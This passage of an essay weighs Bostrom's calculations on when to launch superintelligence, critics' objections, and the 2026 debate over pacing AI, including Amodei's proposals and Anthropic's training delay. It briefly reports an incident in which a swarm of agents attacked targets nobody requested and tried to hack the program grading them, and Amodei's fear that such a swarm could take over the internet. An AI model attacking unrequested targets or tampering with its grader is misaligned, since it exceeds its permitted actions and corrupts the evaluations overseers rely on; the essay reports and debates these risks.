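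Better medicine would weaken the case for building a superintelligence soon. Bostrom imagines that people become confident that, even without a superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for a safer launch would then lead to about as many deaths as waiting less than ten years would now.

### From a longer life that is possible to one that people get

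The thresholds above assume that everyone who survives the launch gets the longer life. But a superintelligence that could stop ageing might never do it, either because it has other aims or because the few people who control it keep the treatment for themselves. Bostrom's paper does not include this possibility as a separate step, but the calculation can be extended to cover it.

Let *c* be the chance that survivors receive the longer lives, and suppose that otherwise they keep the 40 years they would have had anyway. Launching then raises life expectancy if:

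(1 − *x*) × [*c* × 1,400 + (1 − *c*) × 40] > 40

If *c* is 10%, the part in square brackets is 140 + 36, or 176 years. The chance of survival must be above 40 ÷ 176, or about 23%, so the highest worthwhile risk is about 77%.

| Chance that survivors receive the longer lives | Highest worthwhile risk if they would live 1,400 years | If they would live 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97% | 33% |
| 50% | 94% | 20% |
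| 10% | 77% | 5% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5% |

A gain of 1,400 years of life is so large that even a 1% chance of it would outweigh a 25% risk of killing everyone, at least for someone who cares only about average lifespan. This is a mild form of fanaticism, which is also a problem for arguments about the far future. If the gain is only 20 extra years, doubt about whether anyone would receive them makes almost any risk too high.

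The extended formula is still biased toward an early launch, because it assumes that survivors are never worse off than before. On LessWrong, where Bostrom also posted the paper, one reader objected that it leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the machines. Another replied that machines better than people at everything would remove the economic reason for servitude. But this would not protect people from rulers who enjoy dominating others.

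### What the critics object to

Many critics object to the starting assumptions of Bostrom's paper, which leave out future generations. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström finds this especially strange because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to make people care about the far future. He calls Bostrom's statement that he is only exploring one moral view a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown the reckless conclusions that readers may draw. Häggström also holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leaving the one that counts future people for later.

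In reply to similar complaints on LessWrong, Bostrom said he would not endorse this view all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers are right to work out what each part implies. He added that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who may live in the distant future. A reader answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

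Even a little concern for future people changes the results a lot. One commenter supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the case with a 50% risk and 5% yearly progress, this would extend the delay from about 9 years to about 22 and cut the risk at launch from 32% to 16%.

Another commenter pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk can also stand for the share of people that launching a superintelligence is expected to kill. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, with the other 3% living for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but the first seems even worse to anyone who cares at all about the future, because the survivors in the second could at least have descendants.

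Bostrom answered that he had never called a 97% risk acceptable. The model shows only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models add some of what it leaves out. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same. That difference is hard to rely on when a company launches a system knowing that it will probably kill everyone. His first answer is better, but in giving it he concedes that a gain in life expectancy does not by itself justify a launch.

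Häggström also thinks the calculations misrepresent what living people want. If someone asked ordinary people what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would react with disbelief rather than answer 95% or even 1%. He argues that building a superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. The comparison with surgery makes this omission stand out, because a surgeon needs the patient's permission however good the odds are.

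Häggström's greatest fear is that policymakers will take Bostrom's paper literally. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could go wrong. But he also offers "swift to harbor, slow to berth" as a possible practical lesson, so it is understandable that readers would treat it as advice.

### The dispute over pace in late 2026

In July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies asked the US government for tools to slow AI if that became necessary, as Stan (2026) reports in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. In September, Amodei (2026) joined the call for slower progress with *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

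Two things had changed Amodei's mind. First, AI was helping to build its successors, and he thought progress had become drastically faster since about that summer. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, a swarm of agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. Amodei fears that a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

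Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because trying to solve alignment with the weak models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Bostrom gives a similar reason for pausing late, but Amodei wants to slow down before superintelligence arrives, not just before people deploy it.

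In November, Amodei (2026) set out some of the details in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposes a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and give outside evaluators access like that of employees. The law would also limit how fast AI could improve itself and, more generally, control the pace of the most advanced development. He argues that developers' choices can change the odds of a good outcome, so AI is not like a roll of the dice with fixed odds. He still opposes a pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

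Anthropic also took some steps without waiting for a law. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. After training each model that advances the frontier, it will also wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) adds that this wait could grow over time.

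Even someone who counts only existing people should consider a 14-day wait a small loss. About 2.4 million people die in that time, or 0.03% of the world's population. Even if the wait delayed every cure by the full 14 days, lowering the risk of extinction by more than 0.03 percentage points would justify it. But researchers may not be able to lower the risk that much in two weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the wait is hopelessly short. If there are six more generations of Claude before AI reaches a critical level, as he imagines, the waits would add only 12 weeks in total. He had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's September proposal to slowing to 50 when the driver needs to stop. He now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50. Mowshowitz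 (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that good choices can make the risks very small without arguing for it. That claim matters more than the length of any one wait, because extra time helps only if developers know how to use it.

Others question Amodei's motives, or his right to decide. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but doubts that the industry should regulate itself. He also points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that the companies' heavy spending could be the real reason for a slowdown. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports that Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, asked why companies need the government's permission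 to slow down.

Amodei replies to Sacks that a company can do only so much alone. He calls six weeks a substantial delay when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and he thinks some agreements between competitors would face legal obstacles without government support. The suspicions about his motives are a good reason to let outsiders check what Anthropic does, but they aren't evidence about whether slowing down is wise. They may have made it harder to persuade politicians. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the companies' warnings met resistance in Washington. Curi (2026), in *Washington's message to AI execs*, found that by October officials were losing patience with AI leaders.

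Yudkowsky and Soares want to go much further than Amodei, with a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Yet Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building a superintelligence eventually, perhaps with the help of people genetically engineered for exceptional intelligence. Soares has also argued that an amazing future requires superintelligence. Both oppose building it soon because they think an early attempt would mean almost certain death.

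With risks that high, a long wait is best even by Bostrom's formula. If launching today carried a 99% risk and safety work removed 1% of the remaining risk each year, the best delay for existing people would be about 36 years. The risk would still be 69% by then, and nobody who cared about future generations could accept that if waiting longer might lower it.

Bostrom's main worries about a ban are that some people might continue in secret or in less cooperative countries, and that governments might exempt military projects. He also worries that if computers and algorithms kept improving, AI could advance explosively once the ban ended. Enforcing the ban might require a dangerous amount of central control, and a temporary ban could become permanent. These objections are stronger against a worldwide ban than against a company pausing to use part of its lead for safety work, since the company's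 pause ends when a competitor catches up. But competition also limits how much safety work the company can do in that time, and a lead of a few months would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei wants.
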